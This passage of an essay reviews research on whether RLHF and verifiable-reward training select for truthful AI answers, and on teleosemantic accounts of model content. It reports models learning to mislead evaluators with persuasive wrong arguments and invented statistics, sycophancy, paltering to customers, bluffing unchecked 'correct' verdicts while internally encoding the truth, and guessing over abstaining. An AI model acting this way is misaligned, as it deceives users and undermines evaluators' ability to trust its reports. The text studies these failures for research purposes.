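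On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So these reward models, trained on human comparisons, often score a response that endorses a mistake above one that corrects it, though they do the opposite on most prompts.

Two features of the design make the exact share uncertain. First, the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they probably differed in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Second, not every question contained a false belief. For example, one asked the model for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

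They then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to another model's answers. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the rewards had favoured agreement and fell on those where they had favoured correction. The same reward model scored the answers in both steps, so this is partly a check that the mathematics works as it should. But it also shows that a gap measured on answers one model wrote on instruction predicts how selection affects sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

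Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is (1/β) times the logarithm of the ratio of the two average weights. In the worked example, this is ½ · log(7.39/3.32) = 0.4. The reward for agreeing is then 0.6, the same as for correcting, and agreement stays at 30%. They prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the policy this penalty produces is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy.

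The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base policy. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply their views. And because the penalty applies only when the user's claim is false, someone has to know that the claim is false, which is information the raters' preferences failed to supply. The penalty therefore doesn't help on questions where nobody knows whether the claim is true.

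### Answers that raters can't check

Sycophancy depends on the user having an opinion. A more general worry is that a model could learn to make its wrong answers convincing even to people who have none. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing people's judgements of the same small models before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a general reward model, built from the preferences of ChatbotArena users, who submit their own prompts and pick the better of two replies. They trained another with a reward model built from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task. In the second task, the model wrote programs. There weren't enough human judgements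 to train a reward model for programs, so Wen and colleagues imitated human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. These rewards correlated with people's judgements (0.59) about as well as people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the outputs without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

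| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more persuasive errors, not different questions. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

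The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and cited invented statistics or better-chosen quotations. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluators found its mistake because it was clearly laid out. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and tried slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

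To test whether any reinforcement learning would have had this effect, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an "oracle" reward, which the model earned only by choosing the correct answer or by passing the full set of tests. This time correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose far less than before. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and the model's unconvincing explanations left many evaluators unsure. The persuasive errors therefore seem to come from what the first rewards measured, and a more accurate model can look worse to the people judging it.

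The models had about 7 billion weights, and evaluators found the tasks hard in the time they had. The exact figures don't apply to current systems. The comparison before and after training is the valuable part, because it shows approval and correctness diverging under fairly ordinary methods, without anyone trying to build a misleading model.

### Claims that stop following the facts

The models in Wen and colleagues' reading task may not have known the right answers. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled what the assistant knew. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In a simulated shop, a customer could see three products and their prices and asked whether any had a certain feature. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it didn't, or told nothing either way,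 with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. A second language model then classified what the assistant claimed.

This comes close to a direct test of the variance condition, since it changes the fact and checks whether the answer changes. Here is how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's information stated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
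| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, changing the fact from "has it" to "lacks it" cut positive claims by about 76 percentage points. After training for immediate user satisfaction, it cut them by only 30 points. Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 when claims are independent of the facts and 1 when they match perfectly. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The older Llama-2-7b changed similarly. The answers still depended partly on the facts, but the errors now overwhelmingly favoured what the customer hoped to hear.

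To test whether RLHF had made the model worse at reading product information, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the relevant option as its "belief". They report that these beliefs changed much less than the model's claims did. The trained model often claimed that the feature was there even when its measured belief was low. They conclude that RLHF had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

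The researchers also measured how closely each model's claims matched its beliefs. Let *p* be the measured probability that the model assigns to a statement being true, and let *y* be 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The index is near 1 when the claims hardly depend on the beliefs, and near 0 when they depend on them closely, whether the model reports its beliefs or consistently asserts the opposite, as a liar would. After RLHF, the index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

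The multiple-choice answer is another output of the same model, produced under a different prompt, so calling it a belief takes some interpretation. Studies of internal activations look for the same gap without relying on a second answer. Even without that interpretation, the trained model still had access to the information, which it used when answering a quiz but often not when serving a customer. This fits selection for approval better than a general loss of ability.

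Liang and colleagues also looked for language that misleads without necessarily being false. One example is paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. A model could therefore score well on a measure of reliability that only counts true statements and still leave its users with false beliefs.

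The shop is an extreme case because a false "yes" about the cheapest product is clearly the pleasing answer. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with assistants in 100 different roles, paltering and three related habits increased by only about 8 to 10 points each. People disagreed a great deal about which answers counted as these habits, although the language model used to classify them matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases. RLHF isn't needed to produce such behaviour. When Liang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unsupported claims rose by about 26 points without any further training.

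### What better-informed raters would reward

Defenders of human feedback can accept the covariance result and point out that it also allows feedback to reduce sycophancy. If raters in the worked example had preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would have fallen from 30% to 16%. Something similar happened on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, where the rewards favoured correction and stronger selection made the answers less sycophantic. Approval is a poor guide to truth when raters are ignorant or easily flattered, but informed raters who value accuracy would select for true answers.

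Comparisons of whole models before and after RLHF also conflict. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found the reverse on the same benchmark. Four small models were trained on a public set of general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and their accuracy fell by an average of 25%. Most of the fall came from the first step, in which the models imitated the preferred answers before any reward training, so the preferred answers themselves were apparently a poor guide to the truth.

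Other results from Li and colleagues hint that those models may simply have learnt to say yes more readily instead. Their agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%. They also improved on a moral test, failing to recognise wrong actions about 40% of the time instead of 57%, but every action in that test was wrong, and the models passed by saying yes when asked whether it was immoral. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training setup, as one would expect from the covariance result.

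Wen and colleagues' oracle run may be the best evidence that informed human judgement can select for truth. In the reading task, the "correct" answers came from panels of three to five people who had answered the questions without a time limit, so the oracle was also a kind of human judgement. Training on it made the model more accurate.

Time alone doesn't explain the difference. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either, yet that reward model still produced errors that fooled more evaluators. One likely reason is that they judged answers together with arguments for them, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer could convince them. The panels only had to answer the questions, so the model got no reward for being persuasive. Another possible reason is that the oracle scored answers directly, without a learned reward model that could add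 mistakes. Wen and colleagues didn't separate these two explanations. If the first is right, raters need to reach their verdicts independently of the answer they are judging, as well as being careful and well informed.

Wen and colleagues consider such judgements too expensive for large-scale training. They are also possible only for questions that some group of people can answer without the model's help. For other questions, developers have to rely on raters whom a persuasive argument might mislead, or find a way to check answers that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

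## The view that automatically checked rewards select for correctness

On questions that a program can check, RLVR typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward doesn't depend on how warm or confident the wording is, or on the user's opinion. If a model trained this way is usually right about such questions, a very direct explanation seems to be that training strengthened its correct answers because they were correct.

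The covariance formula implies that RLHF makes true answers more common only if raters tend to prefer them. RLVR with a perfect checker rewards exactly the correct answers, so the covariance is positive for every question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, regardless of what raters know or prefer. Wen and colleagues' oracle runs fit this prediction. The explanation also connects the standard that selects the answers with their truth, as Schechter asks.

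### One update of GRPO

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. According to Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, it first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper as a way to make training cheaper. Older methods needed a second model to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

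1. The current model produces a group of answers to one prompt, for example eight.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

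Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. (The standard version also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores.) If all eight answers are right or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. So the checker can only reinforce a right answer that the model already sometimes produces.

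### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all knowledge grows in roughly this way. He coined the term "evolutionary epistemology", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, and described the process as blind variation and selective retention: one mechanism generates variants with no information about which will work, and another keeps the ones that do. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) explains that Campbell chose "blind" to cover a broader class of variation than "random" does, although the word has confused people.

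*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* (2026) argues that RLVR is a genuine case of Campbell's process. It concludes that the system should get the credit for the knowledge RLVR produces, rather than the people who wrote the pretraining text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has solved several Erdős problems (open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős), which has drawn attention to whether models can produce new knowledge. Sceptics describe such results as recombinations of the training text, or as the most typical outputs of a model trained on it.

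A model that is right only because its training text was right gets its reliability from that text, but if a checker selected methods that no author had written down, an explanation of the model's reliability has to include the checker.

One objection is that the variation isn't very blind, because a model pretrained on thousands of proofs produces far better candidates than chance would. A defender can reply that the variation is blind as long as the model can't predict which of its eight attempts will pass. That seems fair, but it leaves much of the credit for the quality of the attempts with the people who wrote the pretraining text. There is also some evidence that RLVR adds less than the evolutionary account suggests. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improved its models' behaviour by changing which outputs they favoured, not by reshaping their internal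 representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. Verma titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

Christophe Heintz criticises Campbell for assuming that science develops by blind variation and selective retention. That criticism is weaker against RLVR, because its sampling and selection are explicit in the code. But training retains a tendency to answer in certain ways. When a trained model solves an open problem, the training checker has never tested that solution. Selection may explain why the model has good methods, but someone still has to check the solution.

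### When a program can confirm only one of the answers

The argument so far assumes that the checker tests what we care about, but often it can test only part of that. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case where this makes a great difference.

A model receives a short Python function and has to say whether it is correct. One function should find the *n*-th term of a sequence that starts at *a* and goes up by *d* each time, but the code multiplies *d* by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input that exposes the mistake. For a sequence that starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the fifth term should be 9 and the faulty code returns 7, so a program can confirm the bug. No test can confirm the answer "correct" in the same way, because passing one test, or a thousand, leaves open that the function fails on some other input. So the reward pays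 for "correct" without checking it:

| Model's answer | Function has a bug | Function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | *b* (a bluff) | *b* |
| "Buggy", with an input that exposes a bug | *r* | cannot happen |
| "Buggy", with an input that doesn't | 0 | 0 |

Bottman and Oblomkov had hidden tests that caught every planted bug, but they chose not to use them in the reward. Each buggy function therefore represents one whose bug a real set of tests would miss.

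Let *p* be the probability that an honest attempt succeeds, meaning that the model answers "buggy" and its input does expose the bug. On a buggy function an attempt then earns *pr* on average, while a bluff always earns *b*. If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected advantages are

> bluff: ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) · (*b* − *pr*)  attempt: (*k*/*n*) · (*pr* − *b*)

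Every group that contains both kinds of answer therefore pushes the model in the same direction, towards bluffing if *b* is greater than *pr* and towards honest attempts if it is smaller. If *p* is 0.77 and *r* is 1, training at first favours bluffing if *b* is above 0.77. With *b* at 0.85 and two bluffs in a group of eight, each bluff has an expected advantage of 0.06 and each attempt has −0.02. The exact threshold depends on the algorithm, since dividing by the standard deviation, a step Bottman and Oblomkov left out, would move it.

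In most of their experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced code with small logic puzzles in a language called Datalog, because they could generate as many as they needed and check them exactly. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. To show that it doesn't, the model has to list everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, so it stood in for "correct". They measured a model's honesty by how often it answered "underivable" on puzzles where that was true. Before this training, the main model was 99% honest and its attempts succeeded 77% of the time.

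### A checker and a lottery with the same average pay

In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. It paid *r* to 77% of the "underivable" answers on these puzzles, chosen at random, whether or not the model's list was right. At the start of training, the two rewards had the same expected payoff. Here is how honest the main model was at the end:

| *pr/b* at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
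|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% (three runs) | 0% (one run) |
| 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94–96% (two runs) | 87% (one run) |
| 3.00 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

In the second row, bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, and honesty fell in all eight runs. But the checker rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at writing them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised *pr/b* from 0.95 to about 1.06. Honest attempts then earned more than bluffs, and because the model was still making some, honesty recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. In the lottery runs, bluffs always won because a better list didn't improve the chance of reward.

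In the covariance formula, the lottery's rewards don't covary with the validity of a list, so they can't select for it. The checker's rewards do, and *p* rose only under the checker. A model could also have become more successful by giving up on the puzzles it found hard, but at this ratio that accounted for only about 1 of the 12 percentage points by which the checked runs' attempts beat the original model's. The comparison is good evidence for this view's central claim, that rewards of equal size produce competence only when they depend on correctness.

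It is also good evidence of how limited that claim is. At a ratio of 0.80, the checker was just as accurate, yet every run ended with the model calling every underivable puzzle derivable. The checker selected for valid lists among the honest attempts, but the reward for the unchecked answer determined whether any of those attempts remained.

Across seven conditions, including two code models and a test with arithmetic problems, no run that started above the threshold ended in collapse. Before running the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of winning the race, that every lottery run would collapse, and that the checked runs would stay more honest. None of the three checked runs won, but they ended 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion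 weights, and many results come from one run each, so the pattern is better established than the exact thresholds.

### Paying too much for the honest answer

Raising the reward for the honest answer would affect the model's answers on correct functions as well as buggy ones, because part of what it learns is a general inclination towards one verdict.

This causes trouble in both directions. Early in training, functions that really are correct teach the model to say "correct", and the habit spreads to buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov write the full condition for honesty to rise in a single step as

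> *p̃r/b* > 1 + *κ*

where *p̃* is the success rate on the items where the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* is the pull from the items where the bluff's answer is the right one. As the model settles on those items, *κ* shrinks towards zero and only the simple threshold remains. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models started out recognising about two thirds of buggy functions. They dropped to 0% and 7% before slowly starting to recover.

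When the reward for the honest answer is far too high, models start rejecting correct functions. At a ratio of 2, the two models still called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, those figures fell to 45% and 52%. The models caught around nine in ten buggy functions at that ratio, so anyone who measured only that would have thought the training had succeeded. In one run trained only on buggy functions, the model called every correct function buggy within 30 steps.

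Bottman and Oblomkov suggest setting the reward high at first and lowering it once the model's attempts have improved. On the harder puzzles, a model first trained on a reward for valid certificates alone stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where a model without that training had fallen to 4–15%. This works because the model's current success rate is what matters at each step. Choosing the rewards well is delicate, though, because the developer has to measure how often the model succeeds when it tries, using items where the truth is already known.

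### What the collapsed models still encode

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether models that call every puzzle derivable have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They fitted a probe to the main model's activations before the training, left it unchanged, and applied it to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle at random, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time.

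The models' activations therefore still distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles, although their answers no longer did. This supports the word "bluff" and means the checked reward had damaged what the models reported more than what they could work out. But the probe's scores for the underivable puzzles had all risen, so its original cut-off would have classified 55–98% of them as derivable, much as the models themselves did. Recovering the truth from such a model would require some puzzles with known answers to find the new cut-off. The probe also shows only that the activations separate the puzzles, not how the model uses that information when it answers.

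### How often real tests pay for wrong code

These experiments were designed to reward every bluff. Ordinary test suites reward wrong programs less often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a weaker set of tests with training on a stricter one. Of the programs that the weaker tests rewarded, 8.82% failed the stricter ones. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these were actually wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). In the other cases the stricter test was often at fault, for example because it used an input that the task didn't allow. The paper attributes the extra reward to wrong programs that the model was writing anyway, not to the model learning to write more of them.

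Leaks on this scale needn't make training favour wrong answers. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result by Rad and colleagues, who modelled GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. They found that training reduces accuracy only if the checker is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one. A leaky test suite can therefore still select for correct code on average, but it can't select against the particular mistakes it lets through, just as raters can't select against errors they share.

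### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but most checkers evaluate only the answer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics problem with pictures of two pairs of magnets. In the first pair, the two south poles faced each other, so the magnets repelled. The model described them as attracting, reasoned from that mistake and still chose the right option. A checker that compares only the chosen option gives this response full reward, and GRPO then makes all of it more probable, including the mistake about the poles.

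Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are common. *FAPO* (2025) calls them flawed positives and found that they made up 20–40% of the correct answers from various language models. However, they were most frequent early in training and became much rarer later. If training strengthens flawed reasoning whenever it happens to reach a correct answer, why does the flawed reasoning decline?

Training on automatically checked rewards can favour sound reasoning because sound reasoning is rewarded more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and half use flawed reasoning, which leads to it 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6, and a quarter of the correct answers are flawed positives, meaning they were reached through flawed reasoning. Each flawed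 positive gets an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.4, the same as a correct answer reached through sound reasoning. But most flawed attempts fail and get −0.6, so flawed attempts have an average advantage of −0.3 and sound ones +0.3. Training therefore shifts the model towards sound reasoning. Once 80% of its attempts are sound, only about 8% of its correct answers are flawed positives.

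*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also favors correct reasoning. The argument holds as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning on the training problems. That is a safe assumption for long calculations, where mistakes rarely cancel out. It is less safe for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, or for problems that share a quirk a shortcut can use, since the reward does not discourage a bad method that works on every training problem. The paper warns that a model may bring a mistaken bias from pretraining that happens to produce right answers, and that RLVR could then reinforce it.

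Developers can also score the reasoning. In one experiment, *FAPO* used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to find flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and treated them as failures. The model being trained improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) rewarded mathematical solutions mainly by how well their reasoning met a set of criteria. "Miracle steps", where the right answer appears without any valid derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50. Some smaller faults became more common, which the paper attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. These gains show that rewarding only the answer leaves a good deal of bad reasoning in place. But a judge that reads the reasoning can also be persuaded by a bad argument, as the human evaluators in Wen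 and colleagues' study were.

A formal proof checker doesn't have this weakness. To prove a goal in one of the Datalog puzzles, a model writes a list in which every line is either a given fact or follows from earlier lines by a given rule. The program tests each line and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid, even if the conclusion is true. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models only for valid certificates, whichever verdict the model gave, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout training. This is probably the closest any training reward comes to selecting for sound inference itself. It works because someone has already written the facts and rules in a form that a program can read. The checker doesn't test whether those facts are true, or whether the formal goal captures what a person wanted to know.

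### Grading that rewards guessing

A reliable system should also say "I don't know" when that is the best answer, but the usual reward gives nothing for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a blank. A student who is only 5% sure of an answer should still write it down, since it might earn a point and can't lose one. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under all-or-nothing grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers.

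They mainly criticise the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular ones, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by these scores, so the benchmarks also act as a kind of selection. The same reasoning applies to an RLVR reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to training, with a reward for refusing them, restored the refusals.

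Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model that is right with probability *q* then expects to score

> *q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering and 0 by abstaining. The first number is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, an error costs 1 point. With 0.75 it costs 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and with 0.9 it costs 9.

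A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how much the grading scheme matters. It tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a precaution in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the scores imply that the precaution cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the precaution than without it.

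### Calibration

To use such a threshold well, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a similar scoring rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of success.

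Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model's probabilities for some class of statements were consistently too high, scaling them down would reduce its prediction loss, so training should remove the mismatch. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that always produces plausible text must sometimes make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but all-or-nothing grading discourages this.

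Later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI charts reproduced by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is an old model, and its reinforcement learning didn't mainly use automatically checked rewards. But newer systems are overconfident too. In the 2026 tests, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 exactly how errors and abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four had negative total scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Because these are finished products, the result can't show which stage of training made them overconfident.

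Putting the penalty into training doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. The model initially got 70% of the problems right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3 points. At a quarter of that penalty, it still answered nearly everything. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training. It showed some discrimination only at a penalty slightly above break-even, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had often got wrong and 1% of the rest. As with the buggy functions, training seems to have changed the model's general willingness to answer more than its ability to tell which problems it would get right.

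Another approach, which Bottman and Oblomkov credit to Damani and colleagues, has the model state its confidence and scores that as well. The Brier score subtracts from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that is right with probability *q*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*². This is smallest when *c* equals *q*, so the reward selects directly for accurate confidence. But it still needs a right answer to compare with, so it can train confidence only on questions that a checker can already mark.

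## The view that training decides what internal states are about

Training on ratings and training on checked answers can leave models with different habits. Some philosophers think that training also affects what a model's internal states are *about*. On this view, if training gave a state the function of matching the facts, the state is in error whenever it fails to match them. A state whose function is to match human opinion is in error only when it gets that opinion wrong, so a falsehood that every rater endorses doesn't count as a mistake.

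The idea comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* says teleosemantics began in the mid-1980s with work by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. These theories are meant to explain how mental states can be about anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, and their defenders usually want the explanation to fit a purely physical picture of the world.

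### The toad and the fly

A toad shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. A passing fly causes a brain state that triggers the snap, but a moving speck of dirt can cause the same state. The toad seems to have mistaken the dirt for a fly. But if the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about both flies and dirt, and it could never be wrong.

According to teleosemantics, the standard comes from the toad's ancestry. The disposition to snap at small dark things survived because earlier toads that did so often caught flies, which fed them, while dirt never did. The brain state therefore has the function of indicating flies, and it misrepresents the dirt. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the same account of a frog. Snapping at things kept frogs alive because the things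 were food, not because they were small and black. He doesn't choose between "fly" and "nutritious object" as the description of the frog's target.

*Teleosemantics* applies the approach to vervet monkeys, which respond to one alarm call by running into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. Each call is true in the circumstances where the listener's response would help it survive, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake. Their meaning depends on how the listener uses them, not on what was going on in the caller.

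To apply this to a language model, we need to know what counts as success for it, and the obvious place to look is its training. Gradient descent differs from natural selection, but many teleosemantic theories accept that learning from feedback can also produce functions.

### What prediction requires of a state

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, and ask whether any of them are beliefs. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant when I'm not, I haven't made a mistake, but if I believe it, I have, even if the belief makes me more confident in the kitchen. So truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not for all representations.

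They argue that the states of a purely pretrained model don't have this standard. Pretraining scores a model only on prediction, so a state does what it is supposed to do when it helps the model predict. The model might build a detailed and accurate picture of the world along the way. But if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture, not the accurate one, would be doing what it is supposed to do.

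By the same reasoning, proponents of this view say that a pretrained model need not be consistent. Its training text contradicts itself, and a good model of that text will reproduce the contradictions.

This argument moves quickly from the goal of the whole system to the standard for each of its parts. In Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution, the toad's brain state has the function of indicating flies because indicating flies is how it helped toads leave offspring. Similarly, if a state in a language model improved predictions *by* matching the condition of a well, a teleosemanticist could say that matching the well is part of its function. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that a false picture would have been just as good. That is plausible where the falsehood doesn't make predictions worse, but Dalla Riva's theorem describes cases where treating different states of the world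 alike does.

### How fine-tuning could add a standard

Hofweber and colleagues think later training can supply what pretraining lacks. When raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of those states' function. They also suggest that a developer could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or pretrain it on text chosen for being true. Text that was true only by luck wouldn't give the states a new function.

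They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, *as*(*p*), and every way of dissenting, *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then

> *cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the measure won't work for models that can answer contrary to what they believe. It would be hard to apply to the sales assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, because training had made the assistant more likely to say yes to customers regardless of its product information.

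Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), but they start from a different question. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside language without a human reader to supply the meaning. They don't claim that such states would give the model understanding or a mind. In the peer-reviewed version (2026), they require that the states carry information about something in the world and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying it.

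A model trained on text gets its information through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us are in the same position with enriched uranium. We have never been near any, and we learnt about it from others who may not have been either, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

The condition about function is harder to meet. A model's immediate (or "proximate") function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. But a system can do one thing in order to do another, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the further goals "ultimate" functions. In RLHF, developers often tell raters to judge whether an answer is honest or truthful, and truthfulness depends on the world. Training then rewards the model partly for how well its answers fit the facts, which gives it the ultimate function of producing true statements by producing tokens.

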